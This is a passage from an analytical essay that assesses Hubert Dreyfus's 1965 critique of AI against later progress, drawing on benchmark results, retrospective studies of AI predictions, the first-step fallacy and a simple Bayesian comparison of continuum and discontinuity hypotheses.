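The Remote Labor Index is a fairly direct test, measuring how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

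If there is an absolute limit, it lies beyond what the agents of 2025 could do. But the best agent still falls short on most of the freelance projects. Each project also comes with a written brief, so the client has already done some of the structuring that Dreyfus thought only people could do.

Dreyfus's ranking of the areas has held up better than his boundary. He put mathematics among the formal problems and everyday, unstructured activity in the area where he expected computers to do worst. In the month when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best agent failed 59% of ordinary freelance jobs. Someone who ranked tasks by how hard people find them would have expected AI to do better at the freelance jobs than at the proof.

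### Two readings of neural networks

Most of the later successes came from neural networks, and whether they refute Dreyfus depends on what he was claiming.

On the wide reading, Dreyfus was claiming that digital computers can't do certain things, and he was wrong, because neural networks run on digital computers and do many of those things. His statement that machines capable of Area II activities "could not be digital computers" supports this reading. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations for its physics, but he thought this would take far too long. A neural network imitates the brain much more crudely, using simple units with adjustable connections, and this has been enough for many tasks.

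On the narrow reading, Dreyfus was attacking programs that follow hand-written rules, and the success of neural networks supports his argument. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) takes this view, saying that Dreyfus was sloppy and often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with symbolic techniques. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) also cites him on the limits of rule-based systems.

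There is good evidence for this too. Dreyfus approvingly quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a computer in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions." Neural networks fit that description. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their pioneers, said in a 2018 lecture that such a system has a lot of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people." (The remark appears in a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026).)

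Much of Dreyfus's diagnosis holds up on the narrow reading, in which he was talking only about hand-written rules. But on that reading, his paper gives no evidence about what neural networks can't do. Anyone who cites his boundary against today's language models needs the wide reading, which the results have refuted.

### Two retrospective studies

Two studies assessed Dreyfus as a forecaster before large language models existed in their current form.

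Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. For each, they picked out the falsifiable claims, identified what those claims rested on, and asked how believable they would have been at the time. In 1965 Dreyfus was an outsider with no expertise in AI who contradicted the experts mainly on his own judgment, while the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference came from highly qualified people who had thought carefully about the problem. By every reasonable standard the proposal should have been the better guide, but Dreyfus's paper turned out to be more accurate.

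"The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" (2014) calls Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and says that he was often right for the right reasons. It also finds him overconfident, since by 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess. Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI achievements impossible, but the paper gives this no weight because his 1965 text strongly suggests a limit to what AI could achieve.

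This verdict is somewhat generous. Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off, but Mac Hack beat him within about two years. They also chose famous predictions, and an outsider who had been plainly wrong about AI in 1965 would probably not be famous for it now. Dreyfus's case therefore doesn't show how often such outsiders are right, and Armstrong and colleagues say that most are wrong.

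Their paper also summarizes 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. One explanation they offer is that people can forecast achievements that take steady work, but not those that need a new idea. As an example, they asked how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. The solution is now dated to November 2026, which nothing known in 2014 would have pointed to.

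Muehlhauser, who worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, wanted to test the common argument that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because AI has repeatedly been overhyped. He read histories of the field, tracked down the original predictions and read them in context, and tried to imagine what he would have believed at the time.

He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Even near the end of the peak, opinion was divided. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

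This considerably weakens the argument from past hype, because there was roughly one episode of general overoptimism rather than the long series people imagine. One failure is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that AI forecasts always give dates that are too early.

Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the 1965 paper he judged it largely correct about the AI of the 1960s. He admits that he can't know whether he would have thought so without fifty years of hindsight. He reports his judgment as an impression and doesn't go through the paper's claims one by one, so it is weaker evidence than the case study.

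### The first-step fallacy

People still use Dreyfus's modest claim that early successes do not extrapolate more than any other part of his argument. Treating a successful first step as evidence that the last step will succeed is now called the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus credited the idea to Bar-Hillel, the critic of early translation research. The phrase had reached the business press by 1982, when a *Fortune* article quoted by Muehlhauser warned that the fallacy had been common in AI.

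Dreyfus devoted a 2012 paper to the fallacy. He objected that people who call something a first step already assume that there is a last step and that the first one leads toward it.

Mitchell lists this as the first of four fallacies that lead to overconfidence about AI. She quotes Dreyfus's description of researchers "inching along a continuum" on which any improvement counts as progress, "no matter how trivial." Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and the language model GPT-3, which people had hailed as steps toward general AI.

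Mitchell's examples have turned out differently. Chess programs descended from Deep Blue still only play chess. GPT-3 was an early member of the family of models that now prove theorems and complete freelance projects, so calling it a step toward general intelligence looks reasonable today. The argument would still be fallacious if its conclusion were true. Pointing out the fallacy refutes an argument for a forecast but doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Mitchell was careful to leave that question open, writing in 2021 that researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and more data would be enough.

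### Dreyfus in the disputes of 2025 and 2026

Dreyfus died in 2017. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez report that his story is circulating again on social media and in faculty meetings and newsletters, usually as that of a prophet whom MIT punished for being right. They think he was right that human thinking isn't mainly rule-following, but they call it "disingenuous" to use his arguments to reject generative AI. They borrow Papert's distinction between theory barriers and Turing barriers. Face recognition once looked permanently out of reach, until researchers found better methods. In their view, people who take a language model's current errors for a permanent limit are repeating Dreyfus's mistake.

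*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) cites Dreyfus against both symbolic AI and neural networks. It attributes language models' false statements to their design, because the models relate words to one another without living in the world the words describe. This explanation is at least partly testable, since if it is right, bigger models of the same design should keep making things up.

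Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that Dreyfus turned out to be partly wrong about the engineering, and that language models can pick out what is relevant without an endless supply of rules. Shakeri objects that the models only calculate relevance and don't care about anything. In Shakeri's view, a model can assign 60% to one interpretation and 40% to another, but it can't recognize that a situation calls for commitment. This objection has little bearing on timelines, because Shakeri explicitly sets aside whether the machine can perform the task.

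People arguing about AI timelines often repeat Dreyfus's 1965 argument without mentioning him. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said systems pointing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level, were "coming into view," while many academics called such claims marketing. The AI Now Institute objected that companies presented AGI as the next step after ChatGPT with "little proof" of how large that step was.

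In *The First-Step Fallacy*, Bergstrom and West cite the fallacy against a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. They mock the optimist who says that language models can't do math yet but will only get better, though the optimist was right about math. Bergstrom and West also expected serious trouble soon, as companies ran out of human writing to train on. Judging by the freelance projects, Amodei's forecast has not come true either, though it has a year left.

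A stall in progress can mislead people just as early success can. After the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, Quillette's *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence* (2025) called the disappointment a philosophical wake-up call rather than a "technical hiccup". Over the next fourteen months, AI performance on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%.

Some researchers also still make the continuum assumption, now with much better data to support it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place human-level AI and superintelligence on one "continuum of machine intelligence." They estimate that each year computing hardware gets 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective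 computing power. Ten more years at that rate would increase it by a factor of ten billion.

Feigenbaum and Feldman had no comparable trend to draw on in 1963. But this trend is in computing power, and the authors acknowledge that its effect on abilities is harder to predict. They also accept that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes the underlying objection that a scale of progress toward general intelligence assumes a gradual path to it.

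Unlike Simon's, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI predictions. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on other questions) were furthest off. AI experts also expected too little, and company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

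This is good evidence against discounting every AI forecast because of the 1960s. It is weaker evidence about the next decade, since it covers a year and a half of fast progress. Someone scoring Simon's forecasts in 1967 would have concluded just as confidently that AI forecasts should be discounted.

### When to project a trend

A calculation with illustrative numbers can help show how much each kind of evidence should count. It compares two hypotheses. Under "continuum," a method that works on easy tasks will go on to work on hard ones, while under "discontinuity," it will stop at a boundary named in advance. The odds start even and, after each observation, are multiplied by the observation's probability under continuum divided by its probability under discontinuity.

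| Observation | Likelihood under continuum | Likelihood under discontinuity | Probability of continuum afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| Early success on easy tasks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| A stall | 0.4 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Success beyond the supposed boundary | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% |

Early success is barely evidence for either hypothesis, because it was likely under both. Treating it as strong evidence of eventual success is the first-step fallacy. The stall is stronger evidence, so Dreyfus had reason to become more doubtful in 1965, but one chance in three is not enough to conclude that "the boundary is near." Crossing the boundary is the strongest evidence, because it was likely only under the continuum hypothesis.

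The last row applies only if the same method crossed the boundary. Deep Blue roughly meets that condition, since it was a much faster and better version of the search programs Dreyfus had criticized. Translation doesn't, because neural networks succeeded where hand-written rules had stalled. That success was about equally likely whether or not hand-written rules had a limit, so the probability for hand-written rules stays near 33%, even though the claim about digital computers in general has failed.

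So it is reasonable to project a trend once the same method has passed a point where critics predicted it would stop, but only as far as the next point where there is a specific reason to expect a break. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are a reason to expect agents to complete more freelance projects of the same kind, but a much weaker reason to expect them to manage work for which nobody has written a brief.
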